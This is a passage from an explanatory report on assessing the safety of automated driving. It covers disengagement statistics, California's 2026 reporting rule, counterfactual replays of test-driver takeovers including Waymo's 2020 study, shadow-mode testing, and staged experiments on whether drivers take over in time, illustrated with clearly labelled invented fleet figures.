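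Because forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting known data, Merkel fitted the models to only the first two thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the remaining months. The Gompertz model produced no plausible curve. The Musa–Okumoto model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise, though he considered both forecasts broadly consistent with what happened.

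That is respectable, but easier to achieve than it looks, because Merkel plotted running totals. Each total includes all the disengagements before it, so the line can only rise. A smooth curve will usually stay close to such a line for a while, even if the rate in recent months has changed a good deal.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test to eight growth models, using 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models had to forecast how far the fleet would drive before the next one. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's mileage, and repeated this to see whether the results depended on the placement.

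The models gave different forecasts, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers corrected this by *recalibration*, which uses a model's past errors to adjust its next forecast. For example, if a model gives a 50% chance that the next disengagement will come within 8,000 miles, it should come within that distance about half the time. If it does so 70% of the time, disengagements are arriving sooner than the model predicts, and the analyst shortens the distances in the model's later forecasts.

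Recalibration removed most of the bias and brought the models much closer to agreement. At the end of the 51 months, the best estimate was that Waymo's fleet had an even chance of driving another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before its next disengagement. This worked because the researchers kept checking all the models against events instead of trusting one in advance, as a company would if it picked the model with the most attractive curve.

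### Why a falling rate is not a safety claim

Merkel makes a reasonable case for taking the disengagement rate seriously. A driverless vehicle can't go on sale while people still have to take over regularly, so the rate has to fall a long way first. He also finds it plausible that disengagements rise and fall with the accidents that would happen without a test driver. Accidents are too rare to study directly, but Waymo's disengagements were frequent enough to model.

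If test drivers always responded in the same way to the same danger, this would be a good argument. But Zhao and colleagues expect better software to make drivers worse at supervising it, because they pay less attention and are slower to believe that the car needs help. Take two software versions with invented figures:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million km | 100 | 50 |
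| Share that the test drivers miss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Disengagements per million km | 99 | 45 |
| Missed errors per million km | 1 | 5 |

The new software makes half as many errors, and the disengagement rate has fallen by more than half. Part of that fall comes from drivers missing more errors, and the public now faces five times as many uncorrected errors. The rate alone can't show how much of the fall is due to better software and how much to inattention.

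The total rate can also fall while the rate of the most serious disengagements rises. Suppose a fleet has 190 disengagements per million km because the car hesitates at junctions, and 10 because it fails to detect a pedestrian. An update fixes most of the hesitation but makes pedestrian detection slightly worse, changing the rates to 40 and 15. The total has dropped by 73%, but the failures most likely to kill someone have increased by half.

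There is some evidence that the accident rate doesn't always fall with the disengagement rate. Favarò and co-authors, whose study Merkel discusses, examined Waymo's accidents up to 2017 and found that they had accumulated in proportion to distance, so the accident rate stayed about the same while the disengagement rate fell. Merkel replies that human drivers cause many of these accidents by hitting the test vehicle, and that test drivers prevented other accidents. This may well be right, and the sample was very small. But if the accidents mostly reflect other people's driving, they also can't confirm that the falling disengagement rate meant the vehicle was safer.

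Growth models are weakest right after an update, when a seller most needs an answer. If the latest version of Waymo's software had been ten times worse than the one before, the forecast would have stayed at 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement came unexpectedly early. To use the trend as a safety claim, a seller would need an argument that every update makes dangerous failures rarer. Zhao and colleagues say nobody has yet found such an argument and that finding one may not be feasible.

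Companies also test in different circumstances. Towards the end of the period covered by Merkel's data, Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, which didn't require companies to disclose disengagements. It was also finding and fixing faults in simulation and on a private test ground, so its California miles accounted for only part of the effort behind the improvement. A company's disengagement rate may rise when it moves from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre, even though its software is improving.

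Merkel views the models favourably but warns that if a regulator made the disengagement rate a condition of approval, manufacturers might modify their software and tell their drivers not to disengage in marginal situations.

A trend could still have a modest role in a safety argument. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a growth model to supply the prior for their conservative Bayesian method, then confirming it with new driving. The analyst would first have to remove the irrelevant disengagements and add the dangers that drivers missed. The model would also need a record of being right at high confidence levels, which researchers have rarely checked. Even 528 forecasts hardly test this, because about 5 should fail if they are 99% reliable and about 11 if they are 98% reliable, a difference that luck could easily hide.

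### What California changed in 2026

The new rule in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the disengagement reports with reports of takeovers after a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". Such a failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving.

| | Old rule | 2026 rule |
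|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Disengagements after a detected failure, or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate control | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure |
| Who started it | Required | No field for this |
| Cause | Description in plain language | Category, such as software or weather, with a description in plain language |
| Place | Type of road | Coordinates, accurate to about 10 metres |
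| How often | Once a year | Every month |
| Distance | Monthly total for each vehicle | Monthly total for each vehicle |

The text of California's old rule covered a takeover only if the technology had failed or safety required it, although the California DMV describes the rule as covering every deactivation. A driver who switched the system off to buy lunch, for example, had nothing to report. Companies could judge very differently when safety "requires" a takeover, depending on how cautious or confident they were.

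A confident company running the example fleet might report only the 20 faults and the 40 takeovers for danger, 60 in all. If it followed the department's later description, it would report all 400 disengagements. The same test could therefore give a rate almost seven times as high at one company as at another.

The new rule leaves less room for interpretation, but the count still depends on what "malfunction" means. If it means that something broke, the fleet has 20 failures to report. If it also covers software that works as built but misjudges a cyclist, the 50 possible silent failures bring the total to 70. The broader reading seems better because the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the report form has categories for software issues and the actions of other road users. A company could still argue for the narrower reading.

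The 40 takeovers at the edge of the operational design domain probably don't count under either reading, because the rule's definitions list leaving the domain separately from a system failure. The omission is significant for a Level 3 product because the buyer will have to respond to every such takeover.

Under the rule, a company must report a system failure even if its simulation predicts that no crash would have followed. But the company may still conclude, perhaps from the same simulation, that the software was about to brake and so hadn't failed, which in practice can be very close to concluding that no crash would have followed.

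The change is too recent to judge by its results. The rules took effect on 28 April 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. The new reporting began 120 days later, on 26 August, so the first monthly reports were due in September at the earliest.

### Did the old reports offer no insight?

The department's view that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety is largely right about the published rates. A low rate could result from good software, easy roads, inattentive drivers or a strict reading of the rule, and nobody outside the company could tell which. Publishing the rates every year also encouraged journalists and investors to rank the companies, even though the department said the reports weren't meant for that. Stakeholders who commented on the draft wanted the new measure partly because reporting routine takeovers was a burden,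 but that motive doesn't make the statistical objection wrong.

Some of the replacement data will be better. Companies must now report each time the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by 3 metres per second or more. A computer can find these events without anyone judging whether they mattered, and the rate doesn't depend on how nervous the test driver is. But the requirement applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so companies won't have to report a car braking hard for a child on a residential street with a lower limit. It also excludes braking by the test driver, including when the driver brakes because the system didn't.

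But individual disengagement reports can be useful even if the rates aren't. In the example fleet, 30 of the 50 possible silent failures appear in the log as caution. A company that relies on its drivers' explanations will leave those 30 out of its reports to the department, even though silent failures are the most dangerous kind for a Level 3 buyer.

Good supervision makes this worse. A takeover just before a collision is clearly a failure, but a driver who follows an early takeover rule acts before the software has clearly failed, so the best test drivers will tend to produce the fewest reportable failures. A company can still reduce its reported numbers by calling a takeover precautionary, so the new rule keeps some of the old incentive.

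The missing field for who started the takeover is a smaller loss, but it would take only one word to fill in and would separate failures the system signaled from those a person had to notice. The description of the cause may show this anyway. The department can also request sensor data from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure, though it is harder to ask about takeovers that companies haven't reported.

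The department could have kept precautionary takeovers in the reports and required companies to count disengagements separately for danger, caution, comfort, route and planned tests. This would not have been a huge task. The department reports more than 9 million test miles for the latest year, which would mean about 2,900 disengagements statewide at the example fleet's rate. Companies with immature software would have many more to describe, and some companies would classify theirs too favorably, but the department could check a sample against the recordings.

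A manufacturer preparing to sell a vehicle can keep the full log, not only the data California collects. An independent assessor should ask for that log, including the 200 disengagements that the analysts discarded.

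## Estimating what would have happened without the takeover

The example fleet's analysts have kept 200 disengagements to examine. To find out how many would have ended in a collision, they run a counterfactual simulation of each one, replaying it with nobody taking over. Engineers have long used such replays to find faults. Fortune (2016) reported that Google replayed takeovers in its simulator and corrected the software if it would have made the wrong decision. A seller can use the same replays to estimate the collision rate without supervision.

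### How a replay works

Suppose a test vehicle travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake hard for a shadow, with another car 15 metres behind it. The test driver takes over at once and drives on, so the car behind never has to slow down. The analysts can replay this event in five steps, which follow the method that Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe:

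1. They rebuild the scene. The simulator starts with the vehicle's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and with the recorded sensor data.
2. They let the software continue. Here the simulated vehicle keeps braking, at 6 metres per second squared, until it stops.
3. They check whether the vehicle's simulated path overlaps with anyone's recorded path. The car behind didn't slow down on the day, so in the replay it drives straight through the stationary vehicle.
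4. Where paths overlap, they replace the recorded path with a plausible human reaction. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop about 3 metres short, so this replay ends without a collision.
5. If the two still touch, the analysts estimate the severity from what the vehicle hit, how fast and at what angle.

Step 2 should use the software version that was driving at the time. Engineers will have used the disengagement to improve later versions, so a later version would probably do better in the replay than it would in an unfamiliar situation.

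A replay is more realistic than an invented scenario because everything up to the takeover really happened. The simulator has to predict the rest, and its prediction becomes less reliable with every second. An early takeover leaves the simulator more to predict.

### Waymo's 2020 study

The main published example comes from Schwall and colleagues at Waymo. They examined 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) that Waymo's vehicles drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator, and another 65,000 miles without one. They counted every contact, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary vehicle.

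The study counts 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. In 27 of the simulated cases, the operator had prevented any contact. In the other two, contact occurred despite the takeover, but the simulated outcome was worse, so the study counts that instead.

The study grades severity from S0 to S3, using the classes in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults.

| Severity | Meaning | Actual | Simulated |
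|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag | At least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag | The same, and severe enough to open an airbag in any vehicle involved | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3 | More serious injuries, up to critical ones | 0 | 0 |

The simulated contacts tend to be more severe than the actual ones and of a different kind. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo. Vehicles turning or crossing paths accounted for 14 of the 29 simulated contacts but only one actual contact. In one replay, an articulated lorry fails to stop at a stop sign, and the simulated Waymo brakes from 71 to 50 km/h before they collide. Anyone looking only at the actual contacts would conclude that the vehicle's main problem was other drivers following too closely.

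Schwall and colleagues emphasise that other road users made mistakes in nearly all of the 47 events, including the eight severe enough to open an airbag. Even so, Waymo's operators avoided 27 of the collisions. In four replays, a car tries to pass on the right while the Waymo is signalling and slowing for a right turn, and the Waymo turns into it. The other drivers were reckless, but the operators noticed in time. *XMind* (2026), a paper on driving software built around language models, cites work by Nishiyama and colleagues that uses counterfactual simulation to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. This helps engineers decide what to fix, but the unsupervised collision rate has to include both kinds.

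The 47 contacts amount to nearly 5 per million km. This rate can't fairly be compared with police statistics, which leave out most minor bumps. The eight airbag-level events amount to about 0.8 per million km. Schwall and colleagues say 9.8 million km is too little driving to draw meaningful conclusions about serious injuries (S2 or S3 events). They found none, but the 95% upper limit is still about 0.3 per million km. They also simulate only the first impact, so they would miss the harm if it pushed a car into oncoming traffic.

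Waymo used these results alongside other evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls road driving with counterfactual replays a "simulated deployment", which gives a collision rate to compare with human drivers' rate. It also says that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide whether a vehicle is ready. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a different kind of test, in which a release candidate drives through a chosen set of simulated scenarios.

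*XMind* describes some later counterfactual simulation methods that use their outcomes mainly to train or correct driving software, which doesn't require calculating a collision rate.

### The example fleet's unsupervised collision rate

The example fleet's replays give these results (all invented):

| Disengagement | Number | Collisions when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| The system requested a takeover | 60 | 6 |
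| The driver took over, but the software had planned an adequate response | 90 | 0 |
| The driver took over from a possible silent failure | 50 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 20 |

In the six collisions from the first row, the system had requested a takeover early enough for a person to prevent them. In the other 14, it gave no warning, and only the test driver's attention prevented a crash.

Since the fleet had no actual collisions, the calculation is short:

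unsupervised collision rate = 20 collisions / 2 million km = 10 per million km

Another 2 million km would probably produce a slightly different number. If collisions occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 20 gives a 95% interval of 12.2 to 30.9 for the average. A fleet averaging 12.2 collisions would have 20 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one averaging 30.9 would have 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 2 million km gives about 6.1 to 15.4 collisions per million km.

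The clean test record was consistent with a vehicle ten times safer than the human benchmark and with one ten times more dangerous. The replays are clear evidence for the more dangerous vehicle, because even the lower end of the interval is six times the benchmark.

The manufacturer should also count collisions from silent failures separately from those from flagged failures, because a buyer who is allowed to look away will get a warning only before the flagged ones. Silent failures account for 7 collisions per million km (interval 3.8 to 11.7) and flagged failures for 3 (interval 1.1 to 6.5).

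### If other road users react more slowly

These intervals assume that the replays are correct. But in the example with the shadow, whether there is a collision depends on how quickly the driver behind reacts. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react instead of 1 hits the stationary vehicle at about 25 km/h. The analysts have to choose the reaction time because the recording doesn't show what it would have been.

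They can at least repeat the replays with different assumptions:

| Other road users in the replay | Collisions | Rate per million km | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| React half a second sooner | 15 | 7.5 | 4.2–12.4 |
| React as in the main estimate | 20 | 10 | 6.1–15.4 |
| React half a second later | 28 | 14 | 9.3–20.2 |
| Keep to their recorded paths | 45 | 22.5 | 16.4–30.1 |

The estimate triples from the top row to the bottom. All four rates are far above the benchmark, so the choice of assumption doesn't matter much for this fleet. It would matter for a safer vehicle that had one collision under one assumption and three under another, since its rate would be 0.5 or 1.5 per million km.

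The bottom row is a useful extreme but usually too pessimistic, because most drivers brake when the car ahead does. Some studies use fixed paths anyway. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) builds simulations from crash data and keeps the other vehicle on a predetermined path whatever the automated one does. It also counts a result as a near-crash if the time to collision falls to half a second or less. Analysts should count near-crashes in their replays too, since these are the first to become collisions when reactions slow.

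Schwall and colleagues kept the recorded paths fixed unless they overlapped, in which case they simulated a human reaction. This could remove contacts but never add any. That is mostly reasonable, because the usual mistake with recorded paths is a false collision. But it could miss a collision with a cyclist who rode on confidently because the test driver had stopped, and who would have hesitated in front of a moving car.

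Schwall and colleagues also gave each road user a single fixed reaction, although they note that real people vary. Suppose four out of five drivers would narrowly avoid a collision in each of ten replays. A model with one typical reaction counts no collisions, but two should be expected. In Waymo's data, more than 99.9% of disengagements ended without simulated contact, which implies there were over 27,000 disengagements. If a distracted road user would have caused a contact in 1 in 1,000 of these, that would add about 27 contacts and nearly double the simulated total. The real addition is probably much smaller, because most disengagements happened for routine reasons. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes as a possible improvement.

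### What the replays leave out

Replays start from takeovers, so they leave out dangers that test drivers never noticed. This does limited harm to the estimate because the log already shows what happened without a takeover. If there was no collision, the event adds zero to the estimated number of collisions. But the fleet may have avoided collisions by luck. If it had 100 such events, and 1 in 50 would normally end in a collision, analysts should expect two collisions, but the fleet would still have a 13% chance of having none. The Poisson interval allows for such luck, but analysts who find these events in their sample of ordinary driving can measure the risk more directly by replaying them with small changes. According to Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), its simulator can create thousands of variations on one event by changing the timing, speeds and angles.

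Wrongly discarded disengagements leave a more serious gap, because the driver intervened and the log doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. If 2 of the 200 discarded events would have ended in a collision, the example fleet's rate would rise from 10 to 11 per million km. Replays cost little compared with test driving, so the manufacturer might as well replay all 400 disengagements.

### How a simulator can flatter the vehicle

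If the simulated brakes achieve 8 metres per second squared and the real ones only 7, the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 1.7 metres less than the real one, enough to turn a collision into a near miss. Betschinske and colleagues describe replaying recorded drives through new software as common industry practice, but warn that even minor inaccuracies in a simulation can change the outcome significantly. They add that a hardware change, such as moving a camera, can make old recordings unrepresentative.

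The simulator also lacks some of the sensor data it needs. Two seconds after a test driver brakes hard at 50 km/h, the real car has stopped, while a simulated car that kept its speed is about 14 metres further on. The real cameras never recorded the view from there, so the simulator has to construct it. Engineers can avoid this by giving the software the true position of everything nearby, as Liu and colleagues did with Autoware, but then many of the example fleet's 14 silent failures might be missing from the results.

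Another way to construct the view is with a *driving world model*, an AI system that generates video of how a traffic scene might continue. The usual method gives the model the recording up to a certain point and a new path for the car. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that this answers the wrong question because it ignores what the cameras recorded afterwards. In one of their cases, the generated video leaves out a red car that would have emerged from a side street whatever the automated vehicle did.

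Suppose a car comes out of that side street on 1 in 50 approaches. A model given only the earlier part of the recording should show the car in about 1 in 50 videos, while a faithful replay would show it every time. Analysts who relied on the model would usually conclude that the takeover was unnecessary.

Real driving can't show which version is right, because each event happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a simulator to rerun the same scene with a different action, and found that two world models failed to match the correct outcome. The results improved considerably when they transferred the later recorded images to the new camera position and had the model generate only what was missing. Their method keeps other road users on fixed paths, so it suits only the first second or so after the car's behaviour changes.

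Zhao and colleagues find that nobody yet has a rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a measure of risk. An assessor can still test the simulator by replaying drives whose outcomes are known. The easiest test is to replay ordinary driving, where nobody took over, and see whether the simulated car does what the real one did. But the software handled most of these situations well, so the simulator could pass and still be wrong about the dangerous ones.

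Test-track runs provide a stricter check of the simulator. Before starting driverless operations, Waymo compares simulated results with test-track results for the same software, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The example fleet's manufacturer could recreate some of the fleet's disengagements on a track, using a foam dummy, and let the car continue without a takeover. Suppose 20 track runs end in a collision and the simulator predicts only 15 of them. If it misses the same share of collisions in the road events and predicts none that wouldn't have happened, the fleet's estimate should rise from 20 collisions to about 27, or 13 per million km.

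### When the developer runs the replays

The manufacturer owns the recordings, the simulator and the software, so it normally produces the estimate used to decide whether it can sell the vehicle. Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary. Outsiders can read its descriptions of the 47 contacts, but they can't repeat the replays or see the thousands of them that ended without contact.

Some of Waymo's assumptions made its safety results look worse. In one replay, a car is travelling the wrong way at night, and the simulated Waymo stops in its lane. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and wouldn't swerve, so the simulation ended in a head-on collision at 47 km/h. If they had assumed a more alert driver, there might have been no collision.

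A company can also decide whether to publish its results. Waymo's 2016 report lists 124 disengagements and explains how the company replayed the driver-initiated ones in simulation, but its main text doesn't state how many of those replays ended in contact. Liu and colleagues complain more generally that developers disclose little about their internal tests and that third parties do no systematic testing.

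An assessor who has to approve a sale can ask for checks that a reader of a published study cannot. The manufacturer should set the reaction times and define a collision before running any replays. The assessor can then rerun a sample of the replays with slower reactions. The assessor could also keep the outcomes of the test-track check secret until the manufacturer has submitted its predictions, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to match the outcomes.

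### Shadow mode

Manufacturers can also test software without letting it drive. In *shadow mode*, a person drives while the automated system runs in the background and works out what it would do. Its decisions are then compared with the human's, as the law firm Linklaters explains in its introduction to the method, *Shadow mode as the next step towards driverless cars*. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* considers running the software this way in customers' cars. If 100,000 customers each drove 10,000 km a year, they would cover a billion km, 500 times the example fleet's distance, and the software's mistakes would endanger nobody.

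Once the software and the driver choose differently, the recording no longer shows the situation the software would have faced. Suppose the software would move into the left lane to overtake a lorry, but the driver stays behind it. The car's sensors keep recording the view from the right lane. Five seconds later the lorry brakes, and the software decides to brake too, although it would no longer have been behind the lorry. The software might also have cut in front of another driver in the left lane, and the recording can't show how that driver would have reacted.

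Engineers call this the *open-loop problem*, because the software's decisions have no effect on what the sensors record next. Small differences between the software's decisions and the driver's add up over time. If the software would have accelerated 0.5 metres per second squared harder than the driver, the car would be 1 metre further ahead after two seconds and 25 metres further ahead after ten.

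Drivers also hide the software's late reactions when they take over early. If a driver brakes for a queue before the car reaches the point where the software might have started to brake, nobody can tell whether the software would have braked late or not at all.

Counting disagreements between the driver and the software doesn't give a collision rate. A driver may overtake where the software would wait, and both choices may be safe. If they disagree once every 100 km, a billion km produces 10 million disagreements, and engineers have to simulate what would have followed to learn which ones affect safety. As in any other replay, they can't be sure how other road users would have reacted.

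Engineers can limit the problem by restarting the comparison every few seconds from the car's real position, but they then learn only about immediate decisions. Shadow mode is more useful for testing what the software detects. If a driver brakes for a stalled car while the software registers an empty lane, engineers can see without a simulation that the software has made the kind of error that leads to a silent failure.

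## Measuring whether buyers would take over in time

According to the replays, the example fleet's test drivers prevented 20 collisions, 14 of them without any warning from the system. The manufacturer needs to know how many of the 20 an ordinary buyer would have prevented, but it can't learn this from the test log because no buyer was in the car. Researchers therefore stage takeovers. They let volunteers get used to the automation, provoke a failure, and count how often the volunteers fail to prevent a crash.

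Estimating the risk requires one probability that a buyer fails to take over in time after a takeover request, and another for silent failures. Takeover requests matter most at Level 3, while a Level 2 buyer can catch silent failures only by paying attention all the time. Someone might be good at responding to requests but bad at noticing silent failures.

### How to stage a failure

1. The researchers choose failures that the vehicle really has. The example fleet's manufacturer could restage its 20 replayed collisions.
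2. They recruit people who resemble the buyers, and give them only the instructions that come with the car.
3. They let each person drive without trouble for long enough to form habits.
4. They provoke one failure, and record where the person looks, when they steer or brake, and whether the car hits anything.
5. They count a miss if the car has a collision that a timely takeover would have prevented.

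Reaction time alone is a poor measure of whether a driver regains control safely, because a driver who grabs the wheel after one second can still swerve off the road. In *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, Patel and Jung (2025) plan a simulator test in which the lane markings disappear while the car is changing lanes. They count a takeover as late if it comes more than 1.77 seconds after the request, but they also check whether the driver steers too far and leaves the lane.

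Researchers can stage failures in a simulator or on a test track. In a simulator, they can show every volunteer the same hazard and let the crash happen, though the volunteers know nobody can get hurt. On a track, the car and its motion are real, and the obstacle is soft. Track experiments often use the *Wizard of Oz* method, in which a person does some of the driving that volunteers think software is doing.

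A third option is to put cameras and sensors in cars that people use for their own trips. This can show how drivers' attention changes over weeks or months. But researchers can't responsibly stage a dangerous failure among other road users, so they can only record where drivers look, how they respond to harmless takeover requests, and any problems that arise on their own.

Each volunteer can be surprised only once, so a precise estimate requires many volunteers. If 30 volunteers all avoid the crash, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failing to take over in time is still almost 10%. To show that this probability is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 volunteers and no crashes.

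### Responding to a takeover request

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of takeover times. On average, people took over faster in urgent situations, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only on a display. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and if they weren't holding a device or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

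Some of this is bad news for a company selling Level 3 vehicles. The feature's main attraction is that buyers can look away from the road, and a buyer may have gone months without taking over.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 automation, associates takeover alerts with 64.7% shorter takeover times. If that reduction applied to a driver who needed 6 seconds without an alert, that driver would need about 2 seconds with one.

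However, drivers with average takeover times rarely cause the crashes. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that the 129-study analysis uses mean times, that individuals may have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers. The analysis found that takeover times vary more as the mean rises, so anything that slows the typical driver's takeover also produces many more very slow takeovers.

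Suppose half of all drivers take over within 3 seconds, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the spread is 0.5 on the logarithmic scale (a made-up but typical figure), 0.8% of drivers take longer than 10 seconds. If watching a film doubles everyone's time, that share rises to 15%. The median rises by only 3 seconds, but about 19 times as many drivers take longer than 10 seconds.

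A late response isn't necessarily a failure, because a car that follows UN Regulation 157 will stop by itself if the driver doesn't take over in time. Drivers also respond sooner in urgent situations, so one who takes 8 seconds to respond to a routine request may have been able to respond faster but chosen to finish a message first. An experiment with non-urgent requests therefore measures how willing drivers are to respond quickly, as well as how quickly they can.

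Xu and colleagues cite simulations by Lücken, Mintsis and co-authors in which the chance that the car had to stop by itself ranged from 7.7% to 16.2%. These figures follow from the reaction times the modellers assumed. They are a reasonable warning that late responses could be common, but they don't measure how often drivers fail to take over in time.

Taking over in time may not be enough either. In Xu and colleagues' model, drivers start below their normal performance and recover at a steady rate. A driver who starts at 60% of normal performance and gains 5 percentage points per second takes 8 seconds to recover fully. Some experimental evidence supports the weak start. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes work by Navarro and co-authors, who found that people who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less stably, deviated further sideways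 and came closer to a collision than people who had been steering all along.

### Noticing a failure without a warning

The most useful measurement of Level 2 supervision comes from a Swedish test track. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later examined two of those experiments in detail, involving 76 of the drivers. These drivers supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and the drivers had about three seconds to respond.

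Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, even though all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise continuously and had explained that the car might not handle objects in its lane. Sixty of the drivers had also had classroom training. Drivers could briefly see the object from the top of a rise, 11 seconds before the car reached it, and many visibly reacted at about that point but then waited. Of the 21 who crashed, 10 never steered, 7 never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

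Pipkorn and colleagues' counts allow several comparisons:

| Drivers | Number | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could let go of the wheel | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the rubbish bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Drivers hit the car about as often as the bag of rubbish, so indifference to hitting a bag probably doesn't explain the collisions. Keeping their hands on the wheel didn't help drivers avoid a collision or steer earlier.

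The difference in crash rate by level of trust is striking but probably exaggerated. Drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had just crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. Even with no crashes among 30 drivers, the true crash rate in that group could be close to 10%.

Another experiment makes it more plausible that expectations cause late responses. Pipkorn and colleagues report that Bianchi Piccinini and co-authors compared drivers using adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for the car in front, with drivers using ordinary cruise control, which doesn't. When the adaptive system failed without warning, its users braked later than the other group. The system had always braked before, so they had good reason to wait.

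Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a silent failure, in which the system doesn't work as intended, from a limitation that the manual mentions, such as the rubbish bag. Engineers need this distinction to decide what to repair, but the driver's task is the same in both cases because neither comes with a warning.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged a more complicated failure in a simulator. Their 24 volunteers, aged 23 to 36, rode in a car that steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h. In each of eight automated drives, all under two minutes long, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. The volunteers could steer but not brake.

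In half of the drives, the driver and the software could turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the software's force while the software sensed the driver's (*haptic shared control*). In the other half, the software gave up control when the driver pushed hard enough, and took it back afterwards (*traded control*). Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared control and kept a larger safety margin. This suggests that a manufacturer can lower the miss probability by giving the driver something to do.

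The experiment doesn't provide a miss probability for buyers, though. The analysis covers reaction times, steering and safety margins, not the share of drivers who crashed. The volunteers also knew that the car might misdetect objects, and after the first drive or two they could expect another failure within minutes. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of being in control, which should worry anyone who relies on questionnaires.

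The car's display may also affect whether drivers take over in time. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers in a simulator to six silent failures each. Some hazards were visible, such as roadworks, and others were hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Depending on the group, the windscreen display outlined the objects the car had detected, drew its planned path, did both, or did neither. In the groups shown outlines, an alert driver could work out that the car hadn't detected a pedestrian who had no outline.

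The outlines did most to improve the drivers' awareness of the situation, while the planned path did more to increase their trust. Better awareness is clearly useful, but more trust is a doubtful benefit at Level 2, because the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track tended to be those who trusted the system more.

### Better automation, worse supervision

Canellas and Haga draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, when they object that designers leave people an incoherent set of leftover tasks. The irony is that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, the task they do worst. In the on-road study *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues call the driver's duty to keep monitoring the largest single problem in dividing the work between driver and vehicle.

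Victor and colleagues describe how people supervise automation less well as it improves, and Zhao and colleagues expect the same of test drivers. So a manufacturer that measures the miss probability with this year's software and then halves the failure rate can't assume that buyers will still catch the same share of the failures.

A single buyer would rarely meet one of these failures. In the example fleet, 7 silent failures per million km would have ended in a collision, so a buyer who used the feature for 10,000 km a year would meet one about every 14 years. Even if all 50 possible silent failures in the log count, the buyer would meet one every 4 years. By contrast, the volunteers on the Swedish track waited half an hour, and those in the motorcycle experiment waited less than two minutes.

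There is evidence that drivers supervise better after a recent failure. People take over faster if they have already done so in the same experiment. Louw et al. (2016) put 75 drivers through several events in a simulated Level 2 car and found that they changed where they looked as the events were repeated. But these experiments don't compare people who meet a failure every week with people who meet one every ten years. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size over years of ownership is unknown.

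Most of what is known about behaviour on real roads comes from owners' own accounts. In interviews with Tesla users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, one driver reports no longer paying much attention on familiar roads and being comfortable looking away for 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 420 to 560 metres in that time. Another claims to have gone 44 miles on a motorway without looking up. Automation doesn't explain all of this, since the first driver also used to read the *Wall Street Journal* on a phone while driving a Honda Civic.

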